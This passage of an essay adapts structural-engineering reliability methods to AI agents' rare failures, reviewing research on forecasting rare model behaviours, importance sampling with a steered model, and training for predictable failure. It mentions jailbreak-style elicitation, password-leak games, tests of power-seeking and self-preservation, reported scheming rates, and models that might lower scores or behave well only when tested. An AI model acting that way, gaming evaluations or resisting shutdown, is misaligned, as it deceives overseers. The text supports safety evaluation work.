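The rule of three uses nothing but the test record. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the team believed about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. If the team considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after n clean sessions the chance that the next m will also be clean is

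$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 3,000 clean sessions, the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is about one half, and the chance of a million clean sessions is 0.3 percent. With this prior, the team learns little more than it did from the rule of three.

A different prior can change the answer completely. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini proposed paying more attention to the "probability of perfection", the probability that a program contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. They argue that good design practice and formal proofs are evidence for perfection, not for any particular failure rate above zero. Suppose the team assigns a 50 percent chance that its agent can never send an unsigned payment and, if it can, considers every failure rate equally likely. After 3,000 clean sessions, the probability of perfection rises to 99.97 percent. If the team instead believes that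 an imperfect agent would fail about once in a million sessions, the same 3,000 sessions raise the probability only to 50.1 percent.

It is also harder to claim perfection for a language model than for a short program, because the model gives some probability, however small, to almost anything it could write. A team could make an unsigned payment impossible by having the bank's software reject it, but that would be a property of the software rather than the model.

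Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though other writers have credited them with figures such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. For language models, testers can collect evidence beyond a count of failures.

### Scoring the near misses

A single run in *PropensityBench* shows whether the agent made a forbidden call, but not how probable the call was. If the agent didn't make the call, the probability could still have been 1 in 10, or it could have been 1 in 10 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability as the probability that one fixed input produces a specified unwanted behaviour. If an agent sends an unsigned payment in 3 out of 1,000 runs of the same session, the session's elicitation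 probability is about 0.003.

Their method, developed mostly at Anthropic, starts with a sample of inputs of the kind expected in use. The tester estimates the elicitation probability p of each input and converts it to a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with p, but it has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above one. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and pairs each with its survival, S, the share of inputs that score higher. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score gets a survival of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100. A straight line fitted to these ten points links the score to the logarithm of S. Extending the line to a survival of 1 in n gives the score expected of the riskiest among n inputs, which the tester converts back to a probability:

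$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad \psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also supplies the three families of curves used for floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. In one of these families, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the survival function falls along a nearly straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave this way, partly by analogy with training. Searching more inputs for the worst one is a little like training a model for longer, and a model's error tends to fall predictably with training. This is an intuition, not a proof, so the case for the method depends on how well it works in experiments.

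To illustrate the extension, suppose a team tests 1,000 sessions with its invoice agent. One session in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000.

| Riskiest of this many sessions | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
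| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in sessions adds 0.41 to the score. If the team had run each of its 1,000 sessions once, it would almost certainly have seen no failure, and could have concluded from the rule of three only that the rate was below 3 in 1,000. The line predicts about one failure across a million sessions, which means roughly a 70 percent chance of at least one, even though the riskiest session would fail only once in 15 runs. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the total risk could be high although no single query was likely to cause a failure.

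### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries designed to extract dangerous information, then computed the probability that the tested model would respond to each query with one particular harmful answer. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

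The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the factor fell to between 15 and 30. The comparison model was a lognormal, which describes all the scores by their mean and standard deviation and derives the extremes from those. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the highest probability, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the line through the ten highest scores.

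The contrast was larger in forecasts of how many queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability. The line was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the lognormal model by a factor of 2,000 or more. Like the lognormal model, the reliability index that engineers calculate uses means and standard deviations, though of loads and strengths rather than elicitation scores. These forecasting errors are a reason to doubt that we can learn much about a language model's rarest failures from its typical behaviour.

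In a second set of experiments, closer to alignment, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer), each of which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a job and a personality. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying its own weights elsewhere, each with one misaligned option, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal model. When no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely one, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28. These errors are small partly because many of the probabilities were large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's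 choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it has a payment tool and a deadline.

The method needs no pressure scale. It measures each input's risk from the model's response, so nobody has to decide how much pressure a threat adds compared with a deadline. If the inputs are a fair sample of real sessions, the average elicitation probability equals the failure integral. But as with OpenAI's replayed conversations, the result is a failure rate, not a safety margin. A team that wanted both could group its test sessions by pressure and make a separate forecast for each group.

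The forecast depends on the test inputs and the real ones coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only what happens when the number of inputs grows. They warn that adversaries may adapt to the model and that people may use it in new settings. Their largest extrapolation was also less than a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require scoring a billion queries.

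### Measuring probabilities too small to see

Jones and colleagues reduced the computation needed for most of their experiments by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence directly from the language model's output probabilities. This shortcut doesn't work for an agent that can reach an unsigned payment through many different sequences of messages and tool calls. Testers would have to run each session many times, and estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of runs of that session.

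Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of runs with importance sampling, an older statistical technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it writes, which weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample answers from the unsafe version, have another model judge each one, and correct for the fact that the unsafe version gives harmful answers too often:

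$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here P(x) is the probability that the original model would write answer x, Q(x) is the same probability for the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in five, with each harmful answer 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. If the testers had drawn the 500 samples from the original model, they would have had only about a 5 percent chance of seeing any harmful answers.

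The unsafe version has to stay close to the original, or a few answers with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore let the unsafe version write only the opening of an answer, or blend its choices with the original's, and they search for the combination that gives the steadiest results. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, where the questions were harmless.

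They also found that asking once misses most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent. Wording also had a large effect. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. In one case, the riskiest paraphrase raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. An elicitation probability therefore applies to an exact wording, not to a situation. The name of a forbidden tool similarly affected the results in *PropensityBench*.

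Angell and colleagues then used the probabilities for 30 percent of their paraphrases to predict the worst among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. The test was favourable because they split the paraphrases at random, which would usually put versions of the same request in both groups.

Several obstacles make this method hard to apply to long agent sessions. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually lack for commercial models. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with many turns, in which the correction is the product of the ratios for every turn, but they haven't tested it. Such products can vary enormously, so a few runs might determine the whole estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) also point out, in *Training Agents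 to Fail Predictably*, that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. AISI's security exercise, in which test agents acted against real organisations, somewhat supports that concern.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum prefer to extrapolate from inputs that cause no severe failures, and they analyse why the method of Jones and colleagues sometimes misses. They divide its error in forecasting the highest score into three parts, apart from a remainder that is small for some tails but not for all:

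$$\text{forecast}-\text{highest score}=T+C-G+\text{remainder}$$

Noise scatters the ten points around even a perfectly straight tail, and extending a line far beyond them magnifies the scatter. The method also treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale that score is, on average, rarer than that. This makes the line slightly too steep, so forecasts from ten points tend to be too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated in 34 percent of cases rather than half.

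C comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the scores have a heavier tail than the line implies, because the highest scores then lie above the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

G is the error from rare kinds of input that are missing from the test. Suppose one invoice session in 20,000 combines a failed payment system, an absent manager and a supplier's threat, and the agent is much more likely to break its rule in those sessions than in others. A test of 1,000 sessions has a 5 percent chance of including one, while a million sessions in use would include about 50. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores describe only ordinary sessions, and the line through them could be straight and still far too low. Littlewood and Strigini described this situation, in which a specific combination of events causes the failure.

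Real conversations seem to contain such surprises. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. In one example, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues probably used more uniform queries, with fewer rare kinds to miss, because a model wrote all the queries on a given topic from the same instructions.

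A change in inputs between testing and use adds further error. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme scores if the deployment is large enough. A company could therefore show that its test sessions closely resemble real ones and still have no assurance about the one-in-a-million session.

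### Changing the model instead of the forecaster

If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for the rare inputs missing from a test. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its behaviour on common inputs is a better guide to its behaviour on rare ones. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small group, representing the test, and a large group, representing deployment. They forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. A company could then use the same simple line as before, on a model whose tail fits it better.

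The two main test settings were a password game and a grid game. In the password game, prompts try to make a small language model reveal a secret password. About 0.3 percent of the prompts are much stronger attacks, so a small sample of prompts usually contains none. In the grid game, an agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15 percent of the grids contain many traps. The table gives the factor by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords or grids. "Direct training" means training the model only to fail less, and calibration means correcting the forecasts afterwards with a formula learned from the training data.

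| Approach | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | below 6 | 6 |
| Direct training | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct training with calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Training for predictability | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictability with calibration | about 75 | 52 |

These factors apply to squared errors, so the typical error became about eight times smaller where the factor was 60 and nearly four times smaller where it was 14. In the grid, direct training did just as well until the researchers added calibration. In the password game, both kinds of training cut the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so few people would need a precise forecast of the remaining risk.

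A version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible is therefore a better test of the idea. It reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, so the typical error roughly halved. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of new WildChat prompts.

Training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. If the forecast is too low, training can reduce the error by making ordinary inputs riskier. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum normally prevent this by blocking adjustments that would raise a score, or by penalising any score that rises above its original value.

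A subtler risk is that a model could learn to lower its scores without becoming safer. The password score depends only on the first word of a reply, so a model could lower it and still leak the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. If an agent recognises tests, training might make it predictable only in tests, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

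The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems are thought to have, and the tasks were much simpler than running an accounts department. The training also needs scores for as many inputs as there are in the deployment it imitates, so it saves effort mainly when a company has to make many later forecasts from small samples. Above all, the rare inputs must appear in the training data. If no training session combines the failed payment system, the absent manager and the threat, nothing in the training pushes the agent's score for that combination towards the line.

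## What failure rate should the margin achieve?

Even with a perfect forecast of an agent's failure rate, the agent's owner would have to decide whether the rate is low enough. The scatter in loads and strengths does not determine what rate is acceptable. In the worked example with steel and floor loads, setting β at 3 gave a margin of 2.37. With the same scatter, a β of 2 (one failure in 44) gives a margin of 1.78, and a β of 4 (one in 32,000) gives 3.16.

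### Targets in current codes

EN 1990, the standard that underlies all the Eurocodes, bases its target on how much harm a failure would do. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) lists the EN 1990 values for three consequence classes. The failure probabilities follow from the reliability index, β.

| Consequences of failure | β for 1 year | Chance of failure | β for 50 years | Chance of failure |
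|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (CC1) | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Medium (CC2) | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| High (CC3) | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

The one-year and 50-year values express roughly the same level of safety. If a building has a 1 in 770,000 chance of failing each year and the years are independent, its chance over 50 years is about 1 in 15,000, which is close to a β of 3.8. (The years are not fully independent, because a weak building stays weak.)

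National authorities are still responsible for choosing the target, according to *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the committee that revised the standard. The new generation of Eurocodes adds one consequence class below these three and one above.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, also takes into account what extra safety costs. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends these values of β for one year:

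| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The committee considers 4.2 the most common case. That allows about ten times as many failures a year as the Eurocode's medium class. The table does not cover structures for which construction and failure together would cost more than ten times as much as construction alone, if the loss is also large in absolute terms. For these, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

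### Accepted practice and risk to life

Most code writers start from the safety of existing structures, as the bureau did when it calibrated the American factors. For standard steel grades, they can draw on about 70 years of experience with essentially the same calculated safety level, according to Taras (2021), a specialist in steel structures.

Committees give that record more weight than a neater calculation. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) computed β for 810 typical design cases. Under one of the three permitted ways of combining loads, the results ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. To bring them closer to 3.8, the factor for snow would have to rise from 1.5 to 2.35, while the factor for permanent loads would fall from 1.35 to 1.19. Formichi quotes three reasons for caution about such changes: the theory is open to question, the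 track record shows no urgent need, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. Köhler and colleagues also note that nobody has reported higher failure rates in some 20 years of Eurocode use, so people seem to find the performance acceptable.

A code can also limit the risk to each person. Vrouwenvelder writes the condition as

$$P_f\,P(d\mid f)<\text{factor}\times10^{-5}\ \text{per year}$$

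where P(d|f) is the chance that a failure kills a given person. The factor depends on matters such as how voluntary the risk is and what safety costs. If the factor is 1 and a collapse would kill an occupant one time in ten, the building may fail at most once in 10,000 years on average.

Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, describes a different kind of limit, under which designers keep strengthening a structure until saving one more life would cost more than society is willing to pay. Engineers often derive that amount from the Life Quality Index, which combines income and life expectancy. *Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* warns that this index may permit greater risks to life than current designs do. For members whose failure could kill many people, the paper recommends going back to accepted practice.

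### The best height for a dike

Economic optimisation is attractive for a new technology because it needs no record of accepted practice. One of its best-known applications followed the flood of 1 February 1953, which broke Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government's Delta Committee asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, and van Dantzig (1956) published their method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

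In its simplest form, the land behind a dike stays dry if the sea remains below the dike's height h, and everything on it is lost if the sea rises higher. The yearly chance of a flood falls exponentially as the dike gets higher. Raising the dike costs a fixed sum to start and a constant amount per metre. The total cost is

$$C(h)=I_0+k(h-h_0)+\frac{D}{r}\,e^{-(h-A)/B}$$

Here $I_0$ is the starting cost, k the cost per metre, $h_0$ the present height and D the damage from one flood. A and B describe the local sea levels. The rate r is the interest rate minus the growth in wealth. The last term is the amount of money that, invested today, would cover all expected future losses.

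The best height is the one at which another centimetre costs as much as it saves. Setting the derivative of C to zero gives the best yearly flood probability and, from that, the height:

$$p^*=\frac{kBr}{D},\qquad h^*=A-B\ln p^*$$

TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a page from an interactive textbook, gives the Delta Committee's values for South Holland: k is 40.1 million guilders per metre, D is 24.2 billion guilders, r is 1.5 percent, A is 1.96 metres and B is 0.33 metres. The best flood probability is about 8 in a million per year, which requires a dike of 5.83 metres. The next table applies the formula to several heights, starting from the existing 3.25 metres. Costs are in millions of guilders, and any heightening has a starting cost of 110 million.

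| Height (m) | Yearly chance of flood | Building cost | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 1 in 50 | 0 | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 480 | 140 | 3,330 | 3,470 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 161 | 341 |
| 5.83 | 1 in 120,000 | 213 | 13 | 226 |
| 6.50 | 1 in 940,000 | 240 | 2 | 242 |

Building a dike too low costs far more than building it too high. A dike 67 centimetres above the best height wastes 16 million guilders, while one 83 centimetres below it wastes 115 million. Dutch politicians nevertheless chose a standard of 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to 5 metres in this simple model.

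Van Dantzig also allowed for growing wealth and for land that sinks relative to the sea, by an estimated 70 centimetres a century. He knew most of his constants only roughly. The most pessimistic value of every constant together gave a height of 6.73 metres, and he considered about 6 metres reasonably safe. (Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, later called the solution "both incomplete and wrong" because of how it handles economic growth.)

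The formula has no obvious term for human lives, so Van Dantzig tried doubling the damage to include them. Given the losses of 1953, doubling values each life at roughly a million guilders and raises the best dike height by only 23 centimetres in the simple model. He concluded that the right multiplier could not be derived from mathematics and economics, and that the responsible authorities had to choose it.

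The best height is finite because a flood can destroy only what lies behind the dike, every extra metre costs money, and the interest rate exceeds the growth rate of wealth. If D were infinite, any remaining chance of a flood would outweigh any building cost. If r fell to zero, the expected losses of all future years would add up without limit, and the formula would again give an infinitely high dike.

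The exponential tail keeps the best height modest, since a thousandfold increase in D adds only 2.3 metres. If the sea levels had a Pareto tail with an index of 2, there would still be a best height, but the same increase in D would multiply it by ten. Van Dantzig doubted whether a single D could describe the worst floods. Beyond some point the country would lack the resources to reclaim its land, and he could not estimate the chance of such a flood or the loss it would cause.

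### Why engineers call the probabilities notional

The probability in the dike formula is the chance that the sea rises above the dike, not the chance that the land floods. Dutch engineers designed many river dikes for water levels with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,250 and expected the dikes to fail even less often. According to TU Delft, a later national study put their chance of failure nearer 1 in 100, because the soil in or under a dike can give way before the water reaches the top. Since 2017, Dutch standards have limited the probability of flooding itself.

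Building codes also leave out some causes of failure. EN 1990 makes no allowance for gross human error, and the JCSS targets exclude failures from error or ignorance. Engineers call the resulting probabilities notional partly because of these exclusions and partly because the far tails of the distributions are assumed. Köhler describes risk as an attribute of the analysis, not of the physical structure.

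He also explains why a notional probability can still lead to a good decision. The best design depends on how fast the failure probability falls as the structure gets stronger, not on its absolute level. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone leaves a floodgate open, whatever the height of the dike. The best height is still 5.83 metres, since a higher dike would do nothing about the gate, but the land floods more than 100 times as often as the formula predicts. A company that wants to know how many unsigned payments to expect must therefore also count the failures that a larger margin would not prevent.

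Even without human error, competent analysts can disagree about the β of the same designs. Köhler and colleagues found averages between 3.48 and 3.74 for the Eurocodes, all below the target of 3.8. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* used its own probability models and range of designs and reported averages that generally exceed the target.

If we assume that a design at the target reliability is economically optimal, we can calculate the cost of failure that would make it so. Ditlevsen's *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* (1997) shows that two code formats with about equally good justifications can imply failure costs that differ by several orders of magnitude.

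The dike formula, rearranged as D = kBr/p\*, shows how this can happen. If a second method of calculation made every flood probability 100 times smaller, 5.83 metres would still be the best height only if the damage from a flood were 2.4 trillion guilders instead of 24 billion, although nothing behind the dike has changed.

To fix this, Ditlevsen proposes standardising one format as the reference. JCSS's *Reliability* similarly calls for calculating failure probabilities with standardised types of distribution. If an AI company copied only the Eurocode's target of 3.8 into its policy, its team could meet the target by choosing a distribution with a thinner tail. The policy would also have to specify the distributions, the period, the forbidden act and how to count uncertainty about the tests.

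### A target for an agent with a billion sessions

AI developers have nothing like the 70 years of experience with steel, because they replace each version before people have used it long enough to judge its rare failures acceptable. Programmers keep using coding agents that sometimes ignore instructions, but their tolerance of bad edits is weak evidence that a finance department would accept a payment made without the required signature.

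Scale also matters far more for an AI system used in many sessions than for a single building. One failure per million sessions adds up to 1,000 in a billion. If a company applied a β of 3.8 to each session, it could expect about 72,000 failures in a billion sessions. If it instead applied that β to the whole billion, the chance of even one failure would be 1 in 14,000. Assuming independent sessions, each session would then need a failure probability of about 7 in 100 trillion, or a β of 7.4. By the rule of three, the company would need about 40 trillion test sessions without a failure to demonstrate that.

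Van Dantzig's reasoning offers a way to choose between these extremes. Suppose an unsigned payment costs $50,000 on average, and each tenfold reduction in the agent's failure rate costs $200,000 in training and safeguards. If N is the number of sessions, c the cost of a tenfold reduction and D the loss per failure, the cheapest failure rate satisfies

$$Np^*=\frac{c}{D\ln10}\approx1.7$$

The company should therefore accept about 1.7 expected failures in total, however many sessions it runs. The target failure rate per session is then about 1 in 580,000 for a million sessions and about 1 in 580 million for a billion.

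This result assumes that each tenfold reduction costs the same, which is optimistic if the company has to prove the lower rate by testing. Suppose the company spends money only on test sessions, at $1 each, and the agent fails at the highest rate that the tests have not ruled out. The company needs 3/p clean sessions to rule out a rate above p, so the total cost of testing and failures is 3/p + NpD, which is lowest when p = √(3/(ND)). For a million sessions, that rate is about 1 in 130,000, with 8 expected failures. For a billion, it is about 1 in 4 million, with 245 expected failures. So when use grows 1,000-fold, the target rate falls only 32-fold and the expected number of failures rises 32-fold.

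The JCSS guidance similarly recommends a lower reliability target when loads or strengths have a coefficient of variation above 40 percent, because high reliability would then cost too much. AI agents may well vary that much. On purely economic grounds, their unpredictability would be a reason to accept more failures, but few people would want that from a safety standard for systems that could cause serious harm.

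Limits on individual risk avoid that conclusion but ignore scale. For example, an agent that orders medicines might run 100 sessions a year for each patient, with one failure in 100 causing a death. To keep each patient's yearly risk of death at 1 in 100,000, the agent may fail at most once in 100,000 sessions. That limit is the same for ten patients as for ten million, but at that rate ten million patients would mean a billion sessions, 10,000 failures and 100 deaths a year. A regulator who cares about total deaths would have to limit those as well.

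### The thresholds that AI developers work with

In other safety-critical industries, the people who build, use and regulate a system have to agree how much residual risk they will tolerate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers in these industries can derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which do not yet exist for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

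The nearest counterparts are the levels in developers' frameworks, such as Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Feakins and colleagues describe these levels as outlining capabilities that call for safeguards. The levels classify models by how much they could do rather than by how often they may break a rule.

The figures that do appear in this literature may measure something other than an acceptable failure rate. One influential proposal for AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. That definition sets the severity of the event, but a target would also need a limit on how often it may happen. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported cutting the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from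 over 10 percent to under 1 percent. That is a test result, and someone still has to decide whether the lower rate is acceptable.

Feakins and colleagues also note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment would appear to be infinite. With infinite severity, Van Dantzig's formula has no solution. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Applying it still requires a judgment about what is disproportionate.

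### What the EU code requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a safety margin. Independent experts drafted the code as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to companies that only use them.

Under Measure 4.1, each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the main categories of risk, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of risk. The provider applies these criteria with a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk", and may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

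The measure gives no number or formula for the margin, but it requires the provider to consider changes in the source of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment; weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that don't reveal everything a model can do; and safeguards that people might get around or switch off. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to report the details of its margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

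A provider could quantify part of this list. The code names the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one source of uncertainty, and researchers can measure that. For example, the forecasts of rare behaviour by Jones and colleagues were typically wrong by a factor of about 50. A provider with forecasts of that quality and a limit of one failure in a million sessions might require a forecast below one in 50 million. That margin would cover only a typical error, and the provider would still have to justify the limit.

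The code does not require this. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical". A provider can add a margin by treating a moderate risk as one grade higher, but nobody could use that to calculate how many failures to expect in a billion sessions.

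## What margin does the calculation give, and how much does it depend on the assumptions?

The European code leaves each provider to choose its own margin. The engineers' formula could give one, but nobody has measured its inputs for an AI agent, so the calculation here is only an illustration. The base case assumes that the invoice agent's strength varies like that of steel (V of 0.15), that pressure varies like floor loads (V of 0.25), and that the target is one failure in 740 sessions (β of 3). With these borrowed inputs, the agent's typical breaking point must be 2.37 times the pressure of a typical session.

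Duke University gives a β of 4.75 for a failure chance of one in a million, which raises the margin to 3.9. Failures become 1,350 times rarer with a margin only 65 percent larger. This result depends on the small scatter of steel and floor loads, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing from the base case, except the last two, which change more than one.

| Change from the base case | Margin for 1 failure in 740 | Margin for 1 in a million |
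|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 3.9 |
| Correlation of +0.5 between load and strength | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| V of strength doubled to 0.30 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Ten observations instead of known distributions | 3.4 | 25 |
| Doubt about the test (σ_M of 0.3) | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| V of load doubled to 0.50 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto) load, tail index 2 | 20 | 720 |
| V of 1 for both load and strength | 34 | 270 |
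| V of 1 for both, and a correlation of −0.5 | 76 | 940 |

### Which inputs matter most

The logarithm of the margin is the target β times the combined scatter. Raising both coefficients of variation (V) to 1 makes the combined scatter about four times as large, which raises the base-case margin of 2.37 to roughly its fourth power. A lognormal curve through the two published figures for the length of Claude Code's turns has an even higher V, about 2.2. If a team gave its agent a margin of 2.37 and both values of V were really 1, the agent would fail in nearly one session in four.

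JCSS expects a reliability method to report how much each uncertain input contributes to the result. In the base case, the load contributes most of the margin, so doubling the scatter of the load raises the margin to 4.4, while doubling the scatter of the strength raises it only to 3.2. A team with these inputs and a limited budget should therefore study its sessions before refining its tests of the agent.

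In an aerospace example, average strength seems to matter more than scatter. In a NASA paper, *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification*, Verderaime (1992) started from a metal structure with one failure in 10,000 (β = 3.72) and changed one input at a time by 10 percent. Lower average strength cut β to 2.64, or one failure in 250. More scatter in the stress cut it only to 3.47, or about one in 4,000, and more scatter in the strength had even less effect. Averages matter in the invoice example too, where overestimating the agent's typical strength by about a tenth raises failures from one in 740 sessions to about one in 240. But a team could quite possibly misjudge an AI agent's scatter by a factor of four, an error an engineer would probably not make with metals, which have a long record of tests.

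The margin also depends on the shape of the distributions. *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* compared several designs for ordinary buildings, and its sensitivity analyses confirmed that the calculated reliability depends strongly on the statistical models chosen. In the invoice example, the heavy-tailed load raises the margin needed for a one-in-a-million failure rate from 3.9 to about 720. If strength is normally distributed with a V of 0.25, about one agent in 32,000 has a strength below zero, so no margin could bring failures down to one in a million.

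### When pressure and weakness coincide

The base case assumes that load and strength are independent. If their logarithms have a correlation ρ, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\tilde R}{\tilde S}=\exp\!\left(\beta\sqrt{\sigma_{\ln R}^2+\sigma_{\ln S}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_{\ln R}\,\sigma_{\ln S}}\right)$$

Engineers have had a procedure for correlated load and strength since at least *Bivariate Lognormal Probability Distribution* (1984). Here, a negative correlation ρ means that pressure tends to be highest where the agent is weakest, and a ρ of −0.5 raises the margin from 2.37 to 2.8. A positive ρ, which might arise if high stakes also made the agent more careful, lowers the margin.

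Correlation has a limited effect in this formula. Even a ρ of −1 raises the base-case margin only to 3.3. However, a single correlation describes the whole range of sessions, and the rare extremes may follow a different pattern. If the agent's strength were unrelated to pressure in ordinary sessions but collapsed in the worst one in 10,000, the measured correlation would be close to zero and the formula would leave out most of the danger.

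### What ten observations are worth

So far the calculation has treated the scatter as known. If an engineer knows the mean and standard deviation of a normal variable exactly, one value in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. With only ten observations, the engineer has to estimate both, and may by luck have drawn ten values that lie unusually close together. De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2025), in *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing*, use a standard formula for the next value, given n earlier ones:

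$$X_{n+1}=M+T\,S_n\sqrt{1+\frac1n}$$

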